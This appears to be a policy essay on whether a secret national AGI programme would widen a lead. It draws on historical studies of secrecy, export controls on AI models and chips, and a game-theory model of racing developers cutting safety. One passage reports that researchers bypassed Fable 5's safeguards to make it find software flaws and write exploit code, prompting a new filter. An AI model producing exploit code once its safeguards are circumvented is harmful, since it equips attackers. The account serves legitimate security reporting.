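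The usual reply is that advanced chips can take the place of uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines available only from the Dutch company ASML. AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already taken many controlled chips into China, that Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. It still expects export controls to give the leader some time. The Soviet case supports a similar conclusion, since the uranium shortage handicapped the programme but delayed the bomb by much less than American analysts expected.

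The race for the bomb also had a clear end point. In September 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and within weeks the two governments knew that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The article predicts no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A government might not know that a rival had built it, and might take some time to recognise it in its own laboratories. A leader could therefore act on an advantage it did not have, or a follower could panic over a breakthrough that had not happened.

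Outsiders could watch a national project's large data centres. A project on the scale that Berg and Ho describe would need about as much electricity as several large power stations produce, and satellites can see buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Belief in the missile gap ended when the United States could photograph Soviet launch sites, so better observation can correct a serious mistake. Those photographs were useful because each site held a known weapon. An analyst can use a photograph of a data centre to help estimate how many chips it contains, but cannot tell from it whether they are serving customers, testing a new method or training a model that is a year ahead.

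## What past secrecy and exclusion did to research

The atomic race shows how long a secret lead can last, but not how much secrecy hindered American physicists, because nobody ran the same project in the open. Economists have found better comparisons in episodes that changed access to knowledge for some researchers but not others.

These studies measure losses to different groups. Researchers whom a foreign government shuts out are in the position of a closed programme's rivals, so their losses help the leader, while researchers in the country that shuts others out are in the position of the programme itself, so their losses reduce its lead. Later inventors who would have built on the hidden work can live in either country, and they may feel the loss only after the race is over.

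### Science divided by the First World War

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America read the same journals and met at the same conferences. The First World War divided them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one camp. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central camp to punish them for their war work.

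*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After the First World War began, the share of their references to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to references to research from home. They kept citing the other camp's pre-war papers much as before. This suggests that they did not know about the newer work, since hostility would have reduced citations to the old papers too.

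To measure the effect on output, the study compares fields that had depended on the other camp's best papers with fields that had depended on domestic ones. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the other camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published in leading journals fell by 33 per cent relative to the biologists. Italian physicists depended on the other camp even more, and their estimated loss of output is 55 per cent relative to a field that cited only domestic frontier research.

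Losing access to the most-cited 1 per cent of research reduced scientists' output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The fall in the number of papers written was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists with above-median output as for the others. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand per year before the war to roughly zero. Because such papers were so rare, this estimate rests on few of them.

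The war could have damaged research in other ways. The results hold when Iaria and colleagues account for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. Productivity in the dependent fields also fell in the United States, where there were no battles, but with only 11 American fields to compare, the fall narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

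The estimates combine Allied scientists, who organised the boycott, with the scientists they boycotted. Citations fell somewhat more among the Allied scientists. The estimates do not show which group moved ahead.

A closed AGI programme could avoid part of this loss because it could still read what foreigners published, whereas the war delayed journals in both directions. It would lose that access if Chinese developers responded by withholding their papers and open-weight models. Admitting allies might also limit the damage. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own camp suffered a decline about half as large, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no decline.

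### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the US Patent Office the power to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Applicants could not appeal, and after a 1941 amendment they faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the worst-affected year it placed secrecy orders on 61 per cent of radar applications and 71 per cent of cryptography applications. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945.

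In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) uses this sudden end to study how secrecy affected American inventors. He leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after 1945.

Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Allowing for earlier patenting, a firm that had all its wartime applications in a field kept secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm that had hardly any kept secret. The difference was still about 25 points a decade later. Among firms with no government research contracts, it was 40 points in the first five years. Some firms may have gone on inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. But Gross thinks that research itself probably fell, because small firms reacted most strongly and large firms usually find it easier to switch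 to trade secrets.

Secrecy also held back people who might have built on the hidden inventions. A patent filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 became public within months. Among firms without research contracts, patents with short secrecy were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those with long secrecy, after comparison with open patents of the same type and year. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Inventors had missed a generation of improvements but eventually took up the ideas.

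Inventions covered by secret patents also seldom reached the market. About 10 per cent of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the sales catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

The orders kept technology out of public view. Gross took new technical words from the titles of secret patents and tracked their use in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Their use rose sharply only in 1945, when the orders ended. He did not measure whether German or Japanese engineers learned less as a result.

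Contractors for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research, escaped most of the damage. Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations to their patents, and that they did not clearly move away from the affected fields. The office could let them share secret inventions with reliable manufacturers, but they also had government money, so it is hard to know which protected them.

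Staff of a closed AGI programme would be more like these contractors than like the small firms, because they would have a paying customer and cleared colleagues. Secrecy would mainly harm companies and universities outside the programme, which would matter to the programme only if it needed their ideas before the race ended. Even the harm to the country as a whole is uncertain, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

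Such broad secrecy would be a large change from current practice. The Patent Office issued only 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

### Restricted genes and mice

A government can also let people see a technology but limit what they do with it. The sequencing of the human genome provides a test. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, published its own draft in 2001 and let anyone view it. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

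Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared these genes with unrestricted genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each unrestricted gene. Companies and clinics offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

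Part of this difference arose because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance. After allowing for that, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced research and products by 20 to 30 per cent. She also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year of its release. The genes released in 2003 stayed behind those released in 2002 until the end of the data, and the results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

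Researchers could read all of Celera's data, so this case tests the effect of restricting how data is used. Complete secrecy would presumably have hindered outsiders more. Celera's entry may also have helped genetics. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera announced its plans, and many observers attribute the change to competition. A closed developer can therefore prompt an open rival to work faster, which benefits science but shortens the developer's lead.

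Drug companies reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for data they knew would be free within two years. They evidently valued a short lead, although the data did not guarantee them a product.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied the end of a restriction on research. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice, on which Du Pont held rights. The study compared research that built on papers about these mice with research that built on papers about mice outside the agreements. Follow-on research increased, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of directions, and more newcomers entered the field. Williams reports that a 2008 version of the study found a 20 to 40 per cent increase in citations.

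Openness did not reduce the number of new engineered mice, which goes against the argument that people stop creating things when they have to share them. However, the researchers who made the mice were academics, who earn reputation by publishing. A company that spends billions of dollars on an AI model may respond differently.

### A secret that outsiders rediscovered

These studies measure what restrictions did to research, but a closed programme also needs its discoveries to remain exclusive. Public-key cryptography was successfully kept secret but did not remain exclusive. In older ciphers, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

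Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked this out first. Academics in the United States then made the same discoveries without knowing about the British work.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general principle | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| A cipher based on large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
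| A way for strangers to agree on a key | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |

GCHQ kept its work secret for more than two decades, until 1997, but had the knowledge to itself for only two to six years. It made little use of that time, partly because the method needed more computing power than was practical in the 1970s. Diffie and Hellman, working in public, went further and proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Companies later built secure internet payments on this public research.

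Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form, stayed secret for longer. IBM researchers knew about it by 1974 but kept quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, about 16 years later. Outsiders may still not have rediscovered some older secrets, so the known cases probably understate how long secrecy can protect an idea.

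Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas many thousands of people now work on AI. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own four months later, helped by knowing that such a model was possible. A programme that gave no hints might keep an idea to itself for longer, but a lead of 16 years is hard to imagine in such a crowded field. The programme would, however, have the computing power to use its discoveries at once, which GCHQ lacked in the 1970s.

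### State direction without secrecy

Japan's Fifth Generation project was directed by the state but was not secret. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build computers that would use many processors in parallel to reason by logic. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute, and the government spent roughly $400 million. The institute published its results, invited foreign researchers and eventually gave away its software.

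The project produced working parallel machines and trained a generation of computer scientists, but it did not give Japan a lead in AI or create a successful product. The project was open, so secrecy did not cause this failure. The planners committed too early to logic programming and special hardware for it, and they kept to that approach while American companies improved ordinary microprocessors so quickly that cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work.

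A Japanese project of the late 1970s had gone much better. The same ministry helped five companies pool research on very dense memory chips, and in the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in that market. Those companies knew roughly what to build, because the next generation of chips would be a denser version of the last.

A national AGI programme could resemble either project. If larger training runs of known methods are enough, the programme would have a clear target, as the chip makers did. If AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, a centrally directed programme could repeat the mistake of the Fifth Generation. Secrecy would then make the mistake harder to correct, because outside critics would not know which approach the programme had chosen.

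The project also alarmed other governments, although it was public and presented as research. Within about two years of its start, the United States, Britain and the European Community had begun large computing programmes of their own.

### Copying from behind a barrier

The Soviet computer industry shows what can happen when a country copies a leader it cannot freely trade with. In the 1960s Soviet engineers designed their own computers, and the best, such as the BESM-6, were respectable. But different models could not run one another's programs, and software was scarce. At the end of the decade the government decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, so that users could run the large stock of software written for it. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, opposed the decision.

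Western export controls denied Soviet engineers most advanced computers, so they worked from published manuals and the machines they could obtain. IBM announced System/360 in 1964. The first Soviet equivalents appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370. Soviet counterparts to the 370 followed in the late 1970s, so the lag was about seven or eight years in both generations.

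Copying gave Soviet users standard machines and a great deal of software, but it took engineers away from original designs. The trade barrier was only one reason for the Soviet lag. Soviet factories made unreliable components and had little incentive to please customers, so the industry might have fallen behind even with free trade.

The earlier catch-up equation helps explain why copying can be risky for the follower. With no feedback from AI-run research, a follower whose own pace (f) is 2/3 and whose catch-up rate (c) is 1 stays 4 months behind. If it moves researchers from original work to copying, so that f falls to 1/3 and c rises to 2, it still stays 4 months behind. But if the leader then cuts off everything the follower was copying, the gap grows by 8 months a year, instead of the 4 it would have grown by if those researchers had stayed on original work.

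This would favour a closed programme if Chinese developers had come to depend on distillation. The Soviet case also has a less encouraging lesson for the leader, because IBM could not stop the copying even with export controls. The United States kept its lead mainly because IBM and its American competitors kept improving their machines, which they sold worldwide.

### How much slowing a lead can bear

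None of these cases concerns modern AI, and a study of AI secrecy as good as the historical ones would be hard to do today. The leading companies began withholding most of their methods only a few years ago, and there has been no mass release of what they withheld like the one in November 1945. The effect of chip export controls is also hard to isolate, because China increased its subsidies and firms stockpiled chips at the same time.

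The historical studies therefore have to stand in for direct evidence, and each fits a different part of an AGI race.

| Study | Whose research it measures | Nearest counterpart in an AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| Iaria and colleagues | Scientists in both camps | Researchers in the closed country and in its rivals |
| Gross | Inventors in the country that imposed secrecy | American firms inside and outside the programme |
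| Williams | Later researchers and product developers | Anyone who wants to build on a restricted model |
| Murray and colleagues | Later academics, after access opened | Outside researchers after a programme releases its work |

The equation for catching up gives the slowdown at which secrecy stops being worthwhile. Secrecy helps the leader by lowering the catch-up rate and hurts it by slowing its own research. If the gap is G years of progress, the two effects cancel when

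slowdown = (fall in the catch-up rate) × G

If a leader is 4 months ahead, G is 1/3. If secrecy then halves the catch-up rate from 1 to 0.5, the gap widens only if the leader's research slows by less than 17 per cent. If secrecy stops the follower from learning anything, the gap widens as long as the slowdown is less than 33 per cent. Against a follower that was already learning little, with a catch-up rate of 0.25, even perfect secrecy fails to widen the gap once the slowdown exceeds 8 per cent. The formula also implies that secrecy helps a leader more when it is already far ahead, because the follower has more to learn from it.

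The losses in the historical studies are often larger than these limits. American biochemists lost 33 per cent of their output relative to biologists, and research on Celera's genes fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Losses that large would usually shrink a closed programme's lead, but it would probably lose less. The biochemists lost access to the other camp's work, whereas the programme could still read whatever its rivals published. People outside Celera would have done most of the missing gene research, but the programme could train AGI without much outside help if its own staff had enough ideas. The American laboratories have already given up some of the benefits of openness, so further secrecy would harm them less than it would have harmed a university department in 1914.

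Supporters of a closed programme can also argue that a short sprint would end before the damage appeared. Gross's results partly support them, since the shortfall in later inventions appeared three or four years after the inventions that were kept secret. But some losses come sooner. Productivity in the dependent fields fell sharply once the First World War began, and papers on Celera's genes increased in the first year after the restrictions ended. A two-year programme might avoid the damage to small firms and their later inventions but still suffer from losing foreign colleagues and their newest ideas. If the sprint took five years, the programme would also start to lack inventions that its own secrecy had prevented.

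## What happens when foreign firms and nationals are shut out

A government can exclude foreigners from AI without hiding anything from its own researchers, and in 2026 both leading states took steps to do so. The United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models for eighteen days in June. In October China proposed requiring licences to export its most advanced models. Neither government had announced a closed AGI programme, which would probably shut out more people for longer.

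### What foreigners lose, and who slows down

A foreign laboratory that loses access to a leading model learns less from the leader, so the catch-up rate in the earlier equation falls. A government that wants this effect may have to exclude allies as well as rivals, because rivals could buy access through resellers, as Anthropic alleges Chinese companies did to distil its models. But most foreign customers are not AI laboratories, and banning a foreign bank, for example, sends a paying customer to another supplier without slowing a rival.

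A shortage of chips slows the follower's own research. If the follower's own pace falls from 5/6 of the leader's to 2/3, the gap between them settles at 4 months instead of 2, assuming a catch-up rate of 1 and no feedback from AI-run research. The leader's chip makers also lose sales that would have helped fund their next designs.

Limits on foreign investment can keep technology in a country, but they also reduce the money available to its firms. Singapore's state fund GIC co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and a programme closed to foreign capital would have to raise such sums from taxpayers or domestic investors. China gave up foreign money in April, when its state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*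 (2026). Founders have less reason to start a company in China if they cannot sell it to the highest bidder.

Excluding foreigners from jobs slows the country in the lead first. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, used papers from a major 2022 conference to trace where leading AI researchers had taken their first degrees. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken them in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would not remove them all.

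Suppose a laboratory with a 4-month lead dismisses its foreign researchers, who are a third of its research staff, and this cuts the follower's catch-up rate from 1 to 0.5. By the earlier break-even formula, the lead grows only if the laboratory slows by less than 17 per cent. That is possible if chips limit its research more than people do, or if AI systems can take over much of the work, but unlikely if the people who leave are the ones who know how to keep a large training run stable.

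Some excluded foreigners would also go to work for rivals. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. China now tries to prevent such losses, and has extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms.

### The American order of June 2026

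Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, which lets organisations use the company's best cyber models to find flaws in their own software. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join.

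On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use older models such as Opus 4.8. Those whose software called the new models automatically had to find and reroute those calls, and National Law Review advised them to identify their foreign staff in case similar controls followed.

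The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found they could do the same. If so, foreigners could still get the capabilities described in that report from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

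Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on an export regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these powers in this way. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to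 have the order set aside.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but a developer that declines now risks a letter like Anthropic's.

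The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). The list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

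Accounts differ on what remained restricted for Mythos 5. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, and Reuters reported on 8 July that only some trusted American organisations had the model. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement that exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer requires a licence. Anthropic's post of the same day explains the difference, saying that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

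After 30 June, no export rule kept Mythos 5 from foreigners. Foreign partners had no access because Anthropic had always chosen who could use the model and now made that choice together with the government. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. A government can evidently keep foreigners from using a model without a published rule, as long as the developer cooperates.

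### China's proposals

Chinese officials were discussing restrictions of their own by early July. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month and discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. Officials also considered making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

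On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a licence would be necessary for the weights and private methods of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
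- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model is thought to have passed the first test, and only four have passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because rankings disagree and the draft does not specify which ones count. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists some outright bans, including one on models trained on what China classes as "core data".

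China's draft export curbs would still leave foreigners considerable access to Chinese AI. The curbs don't cover methods and weights that are already public, and exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights they had never had.

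By early December, only one part of China's expanded export controls was in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the rest as a proposal.

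| Idea under discussion in July | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Licences proposed for weights and methods, with online services exempt |
| New offence for leaks and theft | Not part of the October measures |
| Limits on who may fund start-ups | Registration before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology |

Registration has not stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax took no more than a week to complete the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television. ChinaTalk suspects that the ministry is gathering data to decide what to license. Developers may hurry to publish large models before the rule is final.

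This policy probably began before the American order. China had blocked the Manus sale in April. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them in China, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. In early June, authorities tightened control of overseas deals. China had also used the catalogue before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. The commerce ministry calls the new revision routine and says it targets no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry would probably say this even if it were untrue, but the draft does also cover solar panels and gene therapies.

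The order may still have affected the timing. Two of Reuters' sources said that officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. They feared the model more than the ban, but a government has more reason to suspect such plans when its rival reserves a model for trusted American organisations. Washington's threat of sanctions over Moonshot came between the July talks and the October draft, and it could have mattered as much as the order.

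### Countries without a leading laboratory

The June order cut off America's allies as completely as China, though they were not its target. The sudden loss of both models hurt their cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, including the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. According to HEAL Security, the European Commission responded only that such controls "should not be discriminatory". Europe had little to threaten in return because it has no frontier laboratory.

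Indian companies depend on AI models from both leading states. Tata Consultancy Services agreed to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and a nationality rule would badly disrupt that arrangement. Other Indian businesses build on open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that China's draft export controls make future releases and commercial use uncertain for these businesses. Japan already had closer ties to Washington as a partner in the Genesis Mission.

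The obvious way out of this dependence is for other countries to build a frontier model themselves. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order, sets out what that would take. Leicht's case for doing so depends on two premises, that the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States is too unpredictable for any ally to rely on. If both are true, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one. Leicht finds the evidence for both increasingly strong, and he points out that the US government cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them.

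Leicht's objections to the project are mostly practical. No middle-sized country could pay for it alone, so he proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The United States might respond with pressure on trade or security cooperation, or try to split the coalition by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. Leicht still prefers to bargain for secure access to American models, and he accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that the idea cannot work.

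A coalition would also need time to build data centres. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years, so a coalition that began in the summer of 2026 would open its first large site in mid-2028. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then be 25 times as big as when the coalition started. Britain did not have to match a target that grew every year when it built its own atomic bomb after Congress cut off its access to American atomic secrets.

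The strongest reason for other countries to wait was that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months, so a country that can tolerate that delay does not need a frontier laboratory. However, the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and China's October draft would let Beijing decide which future models foreigners may download. This strengthens Leicht's case in a way that the American order alone did not.

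### What chip controls deny and what they encourage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the resulting shortage has limited the size of Chinese training runs. The largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. That is about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so by this measure Chinese developers were more than three years behind in October 2026. The figures are outside estimates and cover only released models, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close that gap.

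The same Chinese developers were only months behind in ability. They made up much of the difference with efficient designs, such as models that use a small part of their network for each task, and perhaps with distillation. Supporters of the controls can argue that China would have caught up with more chips, and critics that compute matters less than Washington assumed. Both may be partly right. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is good evidence that the controls hurt. They could hurt more if AI systems take over research, because a developer needs chips to run those systems as well as to train them.

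The controls also give Chinese chip makers customers. Before 2022 a Chinese laboratory had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip with less mature software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, though he had reason to stress the loss because he wanted permission to sell there. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before the controls, so they sped up an existing policy of self-sufficiency. The October draft would restrict exports of chip designs and computing clusters, a sign that Beijing now thinks it has technology of its own to protect.

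How soon this undoes the benefit depends on growth rates. Suppose controls leave the follower with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, and its supply would have grown 2.5-fold a year without them. If the controls push domestic growth to a factor of h a year, the follower makes up the loss after

time = ln(4) / ln(h / 2.5) years

With threefold growth this takes 7.6 years, and with fourfold growth just under 3 years. A government that expects AGI within two years would accept that risk, while one that expects a long competition might not. These growth rates are illustrative, and the follower's chip makers may not speed up if they cannot buy the machines they need.

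The United States has not held to either course. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the earlier limits, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no names to its export blacklist for about nine months. S&P Global cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that makes this the longest pause since 2008. Alternately tightening and loosening controls gives the leader the disadvantages of both, because each tightening persuades Chinese buyers that they need domestic suppliers, and each loosening gives them American chips while they wait.

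### Who has access when both states close

In its June order, the government restricted Mythos 5 by nationality, but it then restored access first to a list of trusted employers. From 26 June, a foreign engineer at an American company on the list could use the model, while an American at an unlisted company could not. A closed programme that lasted for years would probably shift in the same way, because large firms cannot easily separate their staff by passport.

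If the United States kept its best models for such a list and China adopted its draft, access might look like this:

| Group | Best American models | Best Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies and listed firms | Yes | Online, unless Washington forbids it |
| Other American firms | Weaker or later versions | Online, unless Washington forbids it |
| Chinese laboratories | No, and fewer ways round the ban | Yes |
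| Close American allies | By negotiation | Online, with new weights under licence |
| Other countries | Weaker versions, which Washington can withdraw | Online, with new weights under licence |

Chinese laboratories would lose less than the table suggests, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to them and they have their own models. Countries that are not in the race would lose the most. Those that have downloaded open weights can keep them, but the weights do not improve. If nobody released better weights for a year, the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index would grow from 8 points to 22 at the recent pace of progress. American and European developers also publish open models and could close part of that gap.

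Some countries have something to trade for access. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply chips or the machines and parts needed to make them, and the Gulf states have money and energy. Most poorer countries have nothing comparable, so they would use whichever models a foreign government allowed its companies to sell them. Under the October draft, China would keep selling them online access to its best models while the United States withheld its own. An American ban meant to protect a lead over China would then give Chinese companies those customers, along with the revenue and information about faults that they provide.

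## How leads and secrecy change the incentive to cut safety

A developer can usually finish sooner if it spends less time on testing and other precautions. How many precautions it drops depends partly on its lead and partly on how much it fears losing. A closed programme may widen the lead, but a rival that expects to be shut out of the results has more to fear from losing. Game theory can show which effect is stronger under stated assumptions.

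### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team that chooses complete safety therefore scores one point lower than it would with no precautions.

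A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Here e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. It can also win by taking fewer precautions, but this requires a safety level just below s − D, so winning is worth almost s − D. The follower prefers to undercut the leader when

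s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the follower will not undercut it:

s = min(1, D/e)

If D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose s = 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would then get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost.

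| Case | D | e | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before closure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Closure raises enmity | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| Closure raises enmity and doubles the lead | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

Closure therefore reduces the danger only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Since enmity (e) cannot exceed 1 in this model, closure does least harm when relations are already terrible. If e is 0.8, closure can raise it by at most a quarter, and increasing the lead by a quarter would offset that.

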